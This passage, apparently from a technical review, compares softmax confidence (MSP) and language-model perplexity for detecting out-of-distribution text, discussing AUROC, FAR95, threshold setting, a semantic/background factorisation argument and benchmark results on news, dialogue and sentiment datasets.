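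A FAR95 close enough to 100% can also reveal a reversed ranking. Hendrycks and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on film reviews from SST-2 and used posts from online newsgroups as OOD texts. The false alarm rate was about 100% for classifiers without pretraining, which were often more confident about the newsgroup posts than about the film reviews. The pretrained models always did better than chance.

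Simply reversing such a detector would be a mistake. The developer has no OOD texts when setting up the system, so they can't know that the ranking will be the wrong way round. A reversed perplexity detector would also catch unusually predictable texts and let through the ones that are hard to predict, including most of those that perplexity normally catches. A very low AUROC is instead a reason to look for the cause, since something in the OOD texts is systematically making them look familiar.

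An AUROC of exactly 50% also doesn't rule out a usable difference between ID and OOD texts. Suppose half of the OOD texts have a higher perplexity than every ID text, and the other half have a lower one. Half of the ID-OOD pairs are then ranked correctly, so the AUROC is 50%. A detector with two thresholds could flag texts with very high or very low perplexity and make no mistakes on this test set. The AUROC doesn't reflect this because it only evaluates detectors with one threshold, although real data will rarely separate so neatly.

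### How many flags are correct?

AUROC and FAR95 are calculated from rates measured separately on ID and OOD texts, so neither depends on how common OOD texts are. Researchers can therefore compare results from test sets with different proportions of OOD texts. However, a developer cannot tell from either number what fraction of the flagged texts will be OOD.

Suppose a website receives 10,000 texts, of which 100 are OOD, and its detector has a FAR95 of 20% with the threshold set to catch 95% of OOD texts. The detector catches 95 of the 100 OOD texts, but it also flags 20% of the 9,900 ID texts, or 1,980. Fewer than 5% of its 2,075 flags are correct. If half of the 10,000 texts were OOD, the same detector at the same threshold would produce 4,750 correct flags and 1,000 false ones, so 83% of its flags would be correct.

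If only 1% of texts are OOD, the false alarm rate at 95% recall would have to be below 1% for half of the flags to be correct. The lowest FAR95 for either MSP or perplexity in the 2021 paper is 3.1%, for perplexity with Yelp as ID and SST-2 as OOD. On the same 10,000 texts, that rate would produce about 307 false alarms and 95 correct flags.

Whether this false alarm rate is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged text. If the system asks the visitor to rephrase the question, a few hundred unnecessary requests may not matter much. If an employee has to read every flagged text, the developer will probably want a stricter threshold and have to accept lower recall. Accuracy is a poor guide to this choice because a detector that never flags anything correctly classifies 99% of these texts.

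### Setting a threshold without OOD texts

Arora and colleagues measure FAR95 at the threshold that gives 95% OOD recall. A developer can't find this threshold without OOD texts, and the standard problem assumes the developer has none. FAR95 in this form is useful for comparing detectors after the fact, but a deployed system would use the same threshold only by luck.

The version with ID recall fixed is closer to practice. The developer sets aside some ID texts that neither model saw during training and computes their scores. To flag 5% of ID texts, the developer sets the perplexity threshold so that 5% of these held-out texts score above it, or the MSP threshold so that 5% score below it. With 2,000 held-out film reviews, this flags the 100 with the highest perplexity or the 100 with the lowest MSP.

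The texts have to be held out because a language model tends to give lower perplexity to text it was trained on, and a classifier tends to be more confident about its training text. A threshold based on the training texts would be too strict for new ones, so the system would flag more than 5% of its ordinary inputs.

The number of held-out texts also matters. With 2,000, chance alone will usually leave the true false alarm rate between about 4% and 6%. With only 100, the threshold depends on the five most extreme texts, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 9%.

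The developer can replace the 5% with a rate based on how many false alarms employees have time to check. If they can check 200 for every 10,000 inputs, the threshold should flag about 2% of the held-out texts. Either way, the developer controls only how often the detector flags ordinary inputs. The share of OOD texts it will catch is unknown because it depends on what those texts are. A small collection of likely OOD inputs, such as refund questions, can give a rough estimate of that share, but only for the kinds of input it includes.

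Even the false alarm rate holds only as long as the ordinary inputs stay the same. If visitors start to write shorter reviews, or write about a new kind of film, the perplexities of their reviews will shift, and so will the share that the system flags. The developer can detect this by tracking how many texts the system flags each week. A sudden rise may mean that more OOD texts are arriving or that the ID texts have changed, and someone has to read a sample to find out which.

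Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue in *Beyond AUROC & Co. for Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance* that the usual measures take too little account of the threshold. They propose the area under the threshold curve, which explicitly penalises a detector whose ID and OOD scores are poorly separated. AUROC does not measure the size of the gap between the scores. If every ID text had an MSP of 0.999 and every OOD text an MSP of 0.998, the AUROC would be 100%, but a slightly misplaced threshold would flag everything or nothing.

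The criticism is fair, but the size of a gap depends on the scale of the score. Replacing perplexity with its logarithm changes the distances between texts but not their order, so any detector built from perplexity could also be built from its logarithm. MSP and perplexity don't share a scale, so comparing them by separation would require choosing how to convert one into the other, and the result could depend on that choice. AUROC avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the texts. That is a good reason to keep it for comparing the two scores, even though a developer can't use it to choose the threshold.

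## Why do the two scores respond to different changes in the text?

An ideal classifier's probabilities depend only on features that help to determine the label, whereas the density of a text (how probable it is under the ID distribution) depends on all its features. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* predicts from this difference that MSP should do better than perplexity under semantic shift and worse under background shift. Its results on real text largely support this prediction.

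### The factorisation argument

Arora and colleagues divide the features of a text *x* into a semantic part *s* and a background part *b*. In a film review, *s* might record how much the writer praises the film, and *b* the film's genre and the writer's style. They assume that the two parts are independent in ID text, so the probability of a text is a product:

*p*(*x*) = *p*(*s*) *p*(*b*)

They also assume that the background *b* is independent of the label *y*, so *p*(*b* | *y*) = *p*(*b*). If *b* is the genre, for example, horror films must get the same share of positive reviews as comedies.

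Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a label for a given text:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*x* | *y*) *p*(*y*) / *p*(*x*)

= *p*(*s* | *y*) *p*(*b* | *y*) *p*(*y*) / [*p*(*s*) *p*(*b*)]

= *p*(*s* | *y*) *p*(*y*) / *p*(*s*) = *p*(*y* | *s*)

The background terms cancel in the last line because *p*(*b* | *y*) equals *p*(*b*). MSP is the largest of these label probabilities, so two texts with the same semantic features have the same MSP, however much their backgrounds differ. Nothing cancels in the density:

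log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*s*) + log *p*(*b*)

When a film-review classifier receives a book review, the background features *b* change but the semantic features *s* stay roughly the same, so the density falls and the ideal MSP doesn't change. When a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers, *s* changes and *b* stays much the same. MSP may then fall sharply, but the density stays fairly high because the tone and vocabulary are familiar.

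The second line of the derivation needs a third assumption, that *s* and *b* are independent among texts with the same label. This doesn't follow from the other two. Suppose that half of all reviews praise the film and half criticise it, and that one in ten of each kind is ironic. The label agrees with the literal words in 90% of the sincere reviews but only 40% of the ironic ones. Positive and negative labels are equally common in both groups, so irony is independent of the label, and the first two assumptions hold. But the ideal MSP is 0.9 for a sincere review and 0.6 for an ironic one. A shift towards irony would therefore lower MSP, even though irony is a background feature by the paper's definition.

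Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had already split the likelihood into a background term and a semantic term. They assign each position in the input to one of the two. In a text, the very common words might be background and the rest semantic. They assume "for simplicity" that the two parts are independent, and concede that it isn't always easy to split a real input this way.

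### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each text has just one semantic feature *s* and one background feature *b*. Positive reviews are normally distributed around *s* = 1, *b* = 0, and negative reviews around *s* = −1, *b* = 0. Within each class, the two features are independent and each has a variance of 1. If the classes are equally common, the probability that a review with features *s* and *b* is positive is 1/(1 + *e*^(−2*s*)), which doesn't depend on *b*.

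| Position (*s*, *b*) | MSP | Change in log-density from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a typical positive review | 0.88 | 0 |
| (1, 5), the same praise in a very unusual background | 0.88 | −12.5 |
| (0, 0), halfway between the classes | 0.50 | +0.07 |
| (4, 0), far beyond the positive class | 0.9997 | −4.6 |

The text at (1, 5) is about 270,000 times less probable than the one at (1, 0), but the classifier's confidence is the same for both, so only density detects this background shift.

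A new class centred on (0, 0) would have the lowest possible MSP. But the density there would be slightly higher than for a typical positive review, because both clusters contribute to it, so a density detector would miss the class. This result depends on how much the clusters overlap. If their centres were at −3 and 3, the density halfway between them would be only about 2% of the density at either centre, and both detectors could catch the new class.

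At (4, 0) the semantic feature has changed a great deal and the density has fallen to about 1% of its value at (1, 0), but MSP has risen almost to 1. MSP detects a semantic shift only when the shift moves the text towards a decision boundary (here, the line *s* = 0), where the classifier gives two labels equal probability.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, describe the same contrast in image classifiers. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the training data, MSP flags an input only if it is closer to a decision boundary than nearly all the training images. A density estimate fitted to the network's last-layer features flags anything outside the training clusters. Pearce and colleagues conclude that the density estimate will usually flag whatever MSP flags, but not the reverse. The text at (0, 0) is an exception because the clusters in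 the example overlap, whereas a trained network tends to push its classes apart.

They also warn that two-dimensional pictures make MSP look worse than it is. A deep network keeps the features that separate its training classes and filters out most others. An unfamiliar image seldom contains these features in their usual strength and combination, so its last-layer activations tend to be weak or oddly mixed. With a typical arrangement of classes, this lowers the classifier's confidence. In the two-dimensional example, such an input would land nearer to (0, 0) than to (4, 0). MSP's failures in their experiments came less from extrapolation beyond the training data than from OOD images whose last-layer activations overlapped with those of training images. Fine-tuned pretrained networks had less of this overlap, which is encouraging for RoBERTa, although the experiments used only images.

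### The simulation with 200 dimensions

Arora and colleagues checked their argument on artificial data with 200 dimensions. As in the two-dimensional example, the in-distribution data consisted of two normally distributed clusters with opposite means in the semantic dimensions and the same mean in the background dimensions. Because they chose the distributions, they could calculate the exact class probabilities and densities without training a model.

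For semantic shift, 40 of the 200 dimensions were semantic. The overlap *r*, the share of semantic features common to the ID and OOD data, varied in steps of 10%, with results averaged over 20 trials at each step. MSP generally had a higher AUROC than perplexity, but both scores were nearly perfect when the ID and OOD data shared no semantic features and close to chance when they shared all of them.

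The paper describes a larger *r* as a stronger semantic shift, but it defines *r* as overlap, so at *r* = 100% the semantic features haven't changed at all. A reader who follows the description rather than the definition would conclude that both detectors get worse as the shift grows.

In the background shift case, the means of both classes move by the same displacement in the background dimensions. MSP can do no better than chance, however large the displacement, because the ideal classifier gives these dimensions zero weight. But the density falls as the displacement grows.

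The simulated data satisfies all three independence assumptions, so these results confirm the algebra but are not evidence about real text. They also show whether density detects semantic shift as well as MSP does, which the algebra leaves open. One might expect it to, because density also includes the semantic features.

### How unchanged features hide a semantic change

Density does worse because the unchanged dimensions add noise. In a normal cluster with a variance of 1 in each dimension, the log-density falls by half the squared distance from the centre. This squared distance is a sum with one term per dimension, and each term averages 1 for ID texts but varies from text to text. Over 200 dimensions, the sum averages 200, with a standard deviation of 20.

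Suppose positive reviews have a mean of 1 in each of the 40 semantic dimensions, and in the OOD texts this mean drops to 0 in 20 of them. The average squared distance rises by 20, which is only one standard deviation, so the AUROC of the density score is about 75%. Without the 160 background dimensions, the squared distance for ID texts would average 40 with a standard deviation of about 9, and the same change would give an AUROC of about 90%.

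MSP has an AUROC of about 99% in both cases. It depends only on the sum of the 40 semantic coordinates, which drops from an average of 40 to 20 with a standard deviation of about 6. (A computer would round nearly all these probabilities to exactly 1, so in practice one would have to rank the texts by the difference between their two logits.)

So MSP does better on this change even without background dimensions. The squared distance counts deviations in every direction equally, while the classifier adds up the semantic coordinates along the line that separates the classes. The change lies partly along that line. If the same 20 coordinates had moved from 1 to 2, the squared distance would have risen by the same amount, but MSP would have moved in the wrong direction.

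Small background changes can also add up. If each of the 160 background coordinates moved by half a standard deviation, the average squared distance would rise by 40, and density would detect the change with an AUROC of about 90%, even though no single coordinate would look unusual.

Perplexity averages over all tokens, so a single unexpected word may have little effect on it. In a request to turn on Bluetooth on a phone that doesn't have it, only one word marks the request as out-of-distribution, and the predictable words around it keep the average close to normal. A change of domain usually affects many tokens, so the small drops in their probabilities add up.

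Ren and colleagues found a similar problem in DNA. They trained a language model on known classes of bacteria to predict a sequence one letter at a time, and tested whether its likelihood could detect new classes. The AUROC was only 62.6%. The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria, so a sequence from an unknown class could receive a high likelihood merely because of its mix of letters.

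Irrelevant dimensions also weaken detectors that use a classifier's internal features. Li and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, scaled by their covariance. When they kept only the combinations of features that best separated ID images from a particular OOD set, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. A developer couldn't do this in practice, because choosing the combinations requires OOD examples. The combinations that worked best for one OOD set also made detection worse on others.

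### Where the assumptions fail

The independence assumptions often fail for real text, because a word's meaning can depend on the background. "Terrifying" is praise in a review of a horror film but a complaint in a review of a film for small children. Replacing the horror reviews in the input with reviews of children's films would therefore change both the background and the relation between words and labels.

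A more basic difficulty is that the ID labels determine which features count as semantic. A feature that doesn't affect the existing labels is background, even if it distinguishes a new class. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used dogs as the OOD class. Training didn't require the network to learn what separates dogs from cats, and their features overlapped heavily. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance, and MSP can't detect a difference that is missing from the features used to compute it. In the two-dimensional example, such a class would be at (1, 5) rather than (0, 0). Although a new class is a semantic shift in the usual sense, only density would detect this one.

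For text, MSP's advantage under semantic shift therefore depends on whether the new class differs from the old ones in features the classifier already uses. A sentiment classifier hardly needs features that separate a refund request from a review, but a classifier with 100 customer-service labels probably has to learn features that are useful for recognising many new requests.

The derivation also describes the true *p*(*y* | *x*), which a trained classifier only approximates. Training constrains the classifier only where there are training texts. Suppose it learns the logit difference 2*s* + 0.3*b* instead of 2*s*. On ordinary texts, where *b* is close to 0, the extra term makes little difference. At (1, 5), it raises MSP from 0.88 to 0.97, and with the opposite sign it would lower MSP to 0.62. A trained classifier can therefore respond to background shift, and whether MSP rises or falls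 depends on what the classifier happened to learn. Arora and colleagues speculate that larger classifiers learn more of these background features.

Background cues are more likely to affect the classifier when they correlate with the label. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, varied this correlation in pictures of waterbirds and landbirds and used scenes of land or water as OOD images. The AUROC was 88.5% when the background was independent of the label, as the factorisation argument assumes, and 79.8% when 90% of the birds appeared against their usual background. The results varied widely over the four runs, but the AUROC also fell on three other OOD sets. These figures are for the energy score, which uses the same logits as MSP and which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed as an alternative to it in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution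 Detection*.

Even when the network has computed useful background features, its last layer may discard them. In RoBERTa-base, this layer receives 768 numbers for each text. With two classes, MSP depends on a single weighted sum of these numbers, so the features can change in 767 other directions without affecting MSP. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) divided the last-layer features of image classifiers into a part aligned with the weights of the predicted class and a remainder. The remainder tended to point in a direction typical of the class for ID images but not for OOD images. About 13 training images per class were enough to estimate these directions on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the separation isn't perfect, because with more than two classes the remainder can still affect the other logits. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) similarly argue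 that the small weights an image classifier learns suppress features that could distinguish known classes from unknown ones.

Discarding background information is often desirable. Li and colleagues note that developers design networks to keep predictions stable under background shifts, so using those predictions to detect those shifts conflicts with that aim.

Density would be a limited score even if the language model were perfect. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a text is OOD depends on the ratio of its density in the OOD data to its density in the ID data, and a model of ID text gives only the ID density. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature whose mean is 0 in the ID data and 2 in the OOD data, with a variance of 1 in both. The correct model of the ID data flags values far from 0 on either side and reaches an AUROC of about 86%. A wrong model centred far below 0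 flags only high values and reaches about 92%, because the OOD data happens to lie on that side.

They found a similar conflict in the features of a real image classifier. They fitted a mixture of normal distributions, one per class, to the ID features, then deliberately made the fit worse by replacing the measured covariance with a cruder one. Detection improved steadily as the fit got worse. So a language model that gives ID text a lower perplexity, because it predicts that text better, may be a worse detector.

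## Which detector wins when inputs belong to unseen classes?

MSP usually wins. Researchers test this case by training on some classes of a dataset and using texts from other classes as OOD. Both groups come from the same source and are similar in length and style, so a detector can't rely much on these background features. Across the two main comparisons, MSP has the higher AUROC on four of the five datasets, by 13 to 45 percentage points. On some of those four, it still misses most of the OOD texts.

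### News stories and encyclopedia entries

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* has two tests of this kind. The first uses News Category, a collection of HuffPost stories sorted by subject. The five most frequent classes are ID and the other 36 are OOD. The second uses DBPedia, whose encyclopedia entries fall into 14 classes that don't overlap. The first four by class number are ID and the other ten are OOD. The AUROCs, in percent, were:

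| Dataset | Perplexity | MSP | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Category | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.0 |
| DBPedia | 75.4 | 88.8 | 99.6 |

MSP beats perplexity by 18.7 points on the news stories and 13.4 on the encyclopedia entries. Using models about three times as large barely changed the news result. RoBERTa-large scored 79.1% with MSP, and GPT-2 medium scored 61.7% with perplexity.

On News Category, MSP also beat the oracle, even though the oracle was trained on real OOD texts. Arora and colleagues' oracle gives each word one fixed weight, regardless of context. The stories are short (about 30 tokens in a later version of the same split), and the OOD stories cover 36 subjects, so many of the useful words will be rare. RoBERTa was not trained on any OOD stories, but it uses context and what it learned in pretraining. The oracle's 72.0% is therefore better understood as a lower bound on what is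 achievable with OOD examples. A RoBERTa model trained on the same OOD texts would probably beat both MSP and the oracle.

Overlap between classes may also have lowered every score. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023) merged the most similar of the dataset's 42 classes to avoid confusion between them, and ended up with 17. Arora and colleagues describe no such merging. If two classes about health fall on opposite sides of the split, a story can count as OOD even though an ID label fits it well. The DBPedia classes don't have this problem, and the oracle is almost perfect on them. The words in the entries are evidently enough to separate the new classes, so MSP, which scores 88.8%, leaves a lot of available information unused.

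### Moving classes out of the training set

Arora and colleagues also varied the size of the semantic shift. They started with the 40 most frequent News Category classes as ID, then moved classes to the OOD side ten at a time. MSP's AUROC rose as more classes moved, and it changed more than perplexity's did. They conclude that MSP benefits from a larger semantic shift because a classifier trained on fewer classes covers less of the semantic information in the test set.

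The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, though, because each step also makes the classifier's task easier. With 40 classes, many of them similar, a classifier will often split its probability between two labels for an ordinary ID story, which gives the story a low MSP. With ten classes this should happen less often, so the ID scores rise and the OOD stories stand out more, even if their own scores don't change. Changing only the OOD classes would separate the two explanations.

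### A suite of eight benchmarks

Two datasets are weak evidence for a general rule. To compare detectors more broadly, Chen and colleagues built eight ID–OOD pairs in 2023, four for background shift and four for semantic shift. The background pairs match SST-2 with IMDB for sentiment, and tweets with Wikipedia comments for toxicity, using each dataset once as ID and once as OOD. The semantic pairs use two news datasets, News Category and AGNews, and two datasets of requests to dialogue systems, ROSTD and CLINC. In the dialogue datasets, a class is an intent, meaning what the user wants the system to do.

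For the news datasets, Chen and colleagues treated four or five classes as ID and the rest as OOD. For the dialogue datasets, their OOD inputs were requests that the original datasets mark as having an unknown intent. The dialogue setup is closer to what a deployed assistant faces, since its users will ask for things that its developer never listed. The models were again RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 small.

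Across the four semantic pairs, MSP had an average AUROC of 77.8% and perplexity 61.0%. The averages hide large differences between the datasets (AUROC and FAR95 in percent):

| Dataset | ID classes | Average tokens, ID / OOD | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, perplexity | FAR95, MSP | FAR95, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC | 150 | 8 / 9 | 95.7 | 50.5 | 19.1 | 97.4 |
| ROSTD | 12 | 7 / 7 | 75.4 | 85.1 | 51.2 | 87.0 |
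| News Category | 5 | 30 / 29 | 75.1 | 57.9 | 72.2 | 93.5 |
| AGNews | 4 | 23 / 21 | 64.8 | 50.7 | 85.1 | 95.8 |

The News Category results are close to those from 2021. MSP scores 75.1%, compared with 78.9% in 2021, and perplexity scores 57.9%, compared with 60.2%. The two teams' perplexity results differ far more on SST-2 and IMDB, so the comparison on unseen news classes seems more reproducible.

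When MSP's threshold is set to flag 5% of in-distribution inputs, it catches 81% of OOD texts on CLINC, 49% on ROSTD, 28% on News Category and 15% on AGNews (100% minus the FAR95 reported by Chen and colleagues). Random guessing would catch 5%.

MSP is therefore a useful detector on CLINC and a poor one on the news datasets. On AGNews, it would miss about 850 of every 1,000 stories from unseen classes. At the same false alarm rate, perplexity detects 13% of inputs from unseen classes on ROSTD, 6.5% on News Category, 4.2% on AGNews and 2.6% on CLINC. The last two results are slightly worse than guessing.

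### The exception: ROSTD

MSP has the better FAR95 on all four datasets, but perplexity has the better AUROC on ROSTD, by almost ten points. The two detectors make different kinds of errors on that dataset.

MSP catches about half of the unknown requests at the 5% false alarm rate, and hardly distinguishes the rest from ID requests. It ranks 24.6% of all ID–OOD pairs incorrectly. The requests it catches account for at most 2.4 points of this, because each of them ranks correctly against the 95% of ID requests that the detector accepts. The other 22 points must come from the 51% of unknown requests that it misses. For those, MSP ranks at most 57% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. The classifier rarely confuses the known intents, with an accuracy of 99.2% on ID requests, but it gives about half of the unknown requests a known label with as much confidence as it gives a typical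 ID request.

Perplexity ranks most ROSTD requests well but gives a few odd ID requests very high scores. At least 5% of the ID requests have a higher perplexity than about 87% of the unknown requests, which makes the FAR95 very poor. When the unknown requests are compared with the other 95% of ID requests, perplexity ranks at least roughly 89% of pairs correctly. The requests average only seven tokens, so an unusual name or a typo could easily give an ordinary request a very high perplexity.

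MSP is therefore the better choice on ROSTD for a developer who can tolerate only 5% false alarms. Perplexity must catch more of the unknown requests at some higher false alarm rates, because its lead in AUROC is too large to come only from rates below 5%. These figures are for GPT-2 small, and researchers have since tested much larger language models on both ROSTD and CLINC.

### What decides the size of the gap?

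In the semantic half of Chen and colleagues' suite, MSP's AUROC rises with the number of ID classes, from 64.8% with four classes to 95.7% with 150. This would make sense if training on many labels forces a classifier to learn features that also distinguish requests from unseen classes. But MSP doesn't need many classes to do well. It reached 88.8% on DBPedia with four, and in the class-moving experiment it improved as the number of ID classes fell.

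Baran and colleagues provide more evidence that a few classes can be enough. They compared eight detectors that work on an already trained RoBERTa-base classifier. These included MSP but not perplexity, so their results cover only MSP's side of the comparison. One set of tests used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups. They trained one classifier on five computing groups, one on four politics groups and one on four sports groups, then tested each on posts from the other two areas. MSP's AUROC was between 89.8% and 95.7%.

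On News Category, with seven of the merged classes as ID and ten as OOD, Baran and colleagues found an AUROC of only 74.2% for MSP. This is close to the two earlier results, even though they had removed the near-duplicate classes. Their texts were much shorter, at about ten words each, and their classifier labelled 82.4% of the ID headlines correctly, compared with 95.4% for Chen and colleagues' five-class classifier. Either difference could have cancelled the benefit of removing those classes.

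The same News Category classifier also gives a cleaner look at how much the similarity of the OOD texts matters. Baran and colleagues ran it on film reviews, for which none of the news labels is meant:

| OOD texts | Average words | AUROC of MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines from unseen HuffPost classes | 9.8 | 74.2 |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 9.5 | 84.2 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 96.6 |

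The unseen headlines and the SST-2 sentences are almost the same length, and the ID classes are identical, so the ten-point difference between them probably reflects how closely the headlines resemble the training data. SST-2 and IMDB both contain film reviews, but the AUROC is 12 points higher for IMDB. A longer text contains more evidence that it is OOD. Alternatively, any 231-word text may be unusual input for a classifier trained on ten-word headlines, in which case length would help only when the OOD texts are longer than the ID texts. The film-review results varied by about three points between training runs, so the differences are approximate.

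Close classes can be hard to tell apart, as in AGNews. Chen and colleagues tested 13 scores on that dataset, including several that use the classifier's internal features, and the best AUROC was 75.9%. MSP's weakness there is therefore partly due to the dataset, and replacing MSP with perplexity would make the result worse.

The 20 Newsgroups tests also point to an influence that has nothing to do with the new classes, namely how well the classifier separates the classes it knows. Swapping the ID and OOD roles of two subject areas leaves their similarity unchanged, yet it changes the AUROC:

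| Pair of areas | First as ID | Second as ID |
|---|---|---|
| Sports and computing | 95.7 | 89.8 |
| Sports and politics | 95.3 | 91.4 |
| Politics and computing | 94.4 | 91.5 |

In all three pairs, MSP does better when the ID data comes from the area with the more accurate classifier. Accuracy was 97.5% for sports, 94.7% for politics and 89.2% for computing. When a classifier confuses the known classes, it gives ID posts a low MSP, which causes false alarms. Three classifiers are too few to establish a rule, and the ROSTD result is a reason not to rely on accuracy alone. But a developer can measure accuracy before any OOD text arrives, whereas they can't measure how similar future classes will be to the known ones.

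For perplexity, the variety of the ID data seems to matter more. CLINC and ROSTD both consist of very short requests, yet the AUROC is 50.5% on CLINC and 85.1% on ROSTD, so short inputs alone don't explain the poor result on CLINC. ROSTD has about 2,500 training requests for each of its 12 intents, while CLINC has 100 for each of its 150. A language model fitted to ROSTD can learn a narrow set of subjects and phrasings and assign a low probability to requests outside it. CLINC's training requests are so varied that a request with an unfamiliar intent, phrased like the others, gets only a slightly lower probability. This explanation fits the two datasets, but nobody has tested it, for example by fitting the language model to a few CLINC intents at a time.

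If this explanation is right, adding intents to an assistant would tend to help MSP and hurt perplexity, which would account for the 45-point gap on CLINC. The news datasets have only four or five classes each, but a class such as politics or business covers a wide range of stories. The stories used to fit the language model therefore already contain most of the vocabulary and style of an unseen class.

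## Which detector wins when the domain, style or task changes?

In most published tests, perplexity detects texts from a new domain better than MSP does. That advantage is not always useful, because the classifier often labels the new texts about as well as the old ones. MSP detects texts from a different task much better than texts from a new domain, but the main studies of that case don't include perplexity.

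### Reviews and sentence pairs

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* has 12 tests of background shift. Six use the sentiment datasets SST-2, IMDB and Yelp, and six use SNLI, MNLI and RTE, in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. Each dataset serves as the in-distribution data against the other two in its task.

The table gives AUROC (in percent) and the change in the classifier's accuracy between the ID and OOD texts (in percentage points). The rows run from the largest gain in accuracy to the largest loss.

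| ID data | OOD data | Perplexity | MSP | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2 | 45.1 | +6.9 |
| RTE | MNLI | 81.4 | 55.5 | +2.2 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 77.9 | 67.1 | −0.1 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9 | 66.2 | −1.8 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 75.7 | 56.1 | −4.4 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 86.6 | 61.8 | −5.0 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 96.9 | 82.6 | −6.3 |
| MNLI | RTE | 68.0 | 76.5 | −8.3 |
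| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9 | 85.9 | −9.3 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 96.7 | 75.6 | −12.2 |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6 | 78.7 | −22.6 |

Perplexity wins 11 of the 12 tests, by 11 to 41 points. The exception is MNLI against RTE, where MSP leads by 8.5 points.

RTE has two labels, while SNLI and MNLI have three, so Arora and colleagues merge two of the three labels to score a classifier across them. The accuracy changes from SNLI or MNLI to RTE are therefore less exact than the other accuracy changes, because they compare a three-way task with a two-way one.

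The exception probably has to do with MNLI itself. Perplexity's two lowest AUROCs are in the two comparisons that use MNLI as the in-distribution (ID) data. Its AUROC is 96.7% with SNLI as ID and MNLI as out-of-distribution, but falls to 75.7% when the same datasets swap roles. SNLI's sentences describe everyday photographs, whereas MNLI draws on several genres of speech and writing. A language model fitted to MNLI is trained on many kinds of prose, so few new domains produce high perplexity. The varied requests in CLINC may have made perplexity a weaker detector of unseen classes in the same way.

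Another experiment fits this explanation. Arora and colleagues split MNLI by genre and used one genre as ID and another as OOD, in 20 combinations. In each, the language model was trained on only one kind of text, and perplexity had the higher AUROC in all 20.

### Do larger models change the result?

Arora and colleagues repeated one of the 12 tests, IMDB against Yelp, with models about three times as large:

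| Models | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and RoBERTa-base | 77.9 | 67.1 |
| GPT-2 medium and RoBERTa-large | 75.5 | 74.5 |

Perplexity's lead over MSP shrank from 10.8 points to one because MSP gained 7.4 points and perplexity lost 2.4. If larger classifiers learn more background features, as Arora and colleagues speculate, MSP should catch up on other pairs too.

One pair is weak evidence for that, and later results don't support it. In 2023, Chen and colleagues compared the same two sizes of RoBERTa, using a detector that measures distances between the fine-tuned classifier's internal features. If the larger network kept more background information, this detector should have improved on background shift. Instead, its average FAR95 worsened slightly, from 81.0% to 83.3%. They didn't repeat the test with MSP, so the 2021 result could still hold for that score.

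### The 2023 re-test

Chen and colleagues ran four background-shift tests, two on sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB) and two on toxicity (tweets and Wikipedia comments). Perplexity had an average AUROC of 74.3% and MSP 65.5%. That agrees with the 2021 result, but averaging the two tasks separately gives a less tidy picture (all figures in percent):

| Tests | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, MSP | FAR95, perplexity | FAR95, MSP |
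|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 89.1 | 71.0 | 36.0 | 84.9 |
| Toxicity | 59.5 | 59.9 | 95.7 | 93.0 |
| All four | 74.3 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 88.9 |

Perplexity's lead comes entirely from the sentiment tests. On toxicity, MSP has a slightly better FAR95 whether the ID data is tweets (89.8%) or Wikipedia comments (96.3%), but both scores are close to chance.

The equal AUROCs on toxicity combine two different results. With Wikipedia comments as ID, perplexity led MSP by 13 points. With tweets as ID, perplexity trailed MSP by 14 points and ranked most pairs of ID and OOD examples in the wrong order. MSP was also slightly worse than chance there, at 48.8%.

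Tweets are hard to predict, even for a language model fitted to them, because they are short and full of names, abbreviations and odd spellings. Wikipedia comments are closer to ordinary prose and give the model more context, averaging 68 tokens against 17 for tweets. So the comments can easily be more predictable than the tweets, even though they are the OOD text. Other detectors can still tell the two sources apart. One based on distances between features from RoBERTa without fine-tuning had an AUROC of 92.8% on this test.

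Arora and colleagues used only sentiment and inference data for background shift, so the 11 wins they report are weak evidence for a task like toxicity detection. Four tests are also too few to show how common such failures are. They are still reason enough for a developer whose ordinary inputs are short and messy not to rely on perplexity to detect tidier ones.

### How much of the difference is length?

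IMDB reviews are about twelve times as long as SST-2 reviews, so a program that only counted tokens would separate the two datasets almost perfectly, as Chen and colleagues point out. Style differs as well. Hendrycks and colleagues describe SST-2 as pithy reviews by experts and IMDB as full-length reviews by laypeople. (Chen and colleagues describe them the other way round, with the audience writing SST-2 and more professional reviewers writing IMDB.)

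Perplexity is averaged per token, but text length still affects it, because longer texts give the language model more context and make the average less noisy. In the 2021 results, perplexity has an AUROC of at least 96.9% in all four sentiment tests that involve SST-2, whose texts are short and terse. In the two tests between IMDB and Yelp, which both consist mostly of full-length reviews, its AUROC is 77.9% and 86.6%. Some of perplexity's best results therefore come from pairing short texts with long ones.

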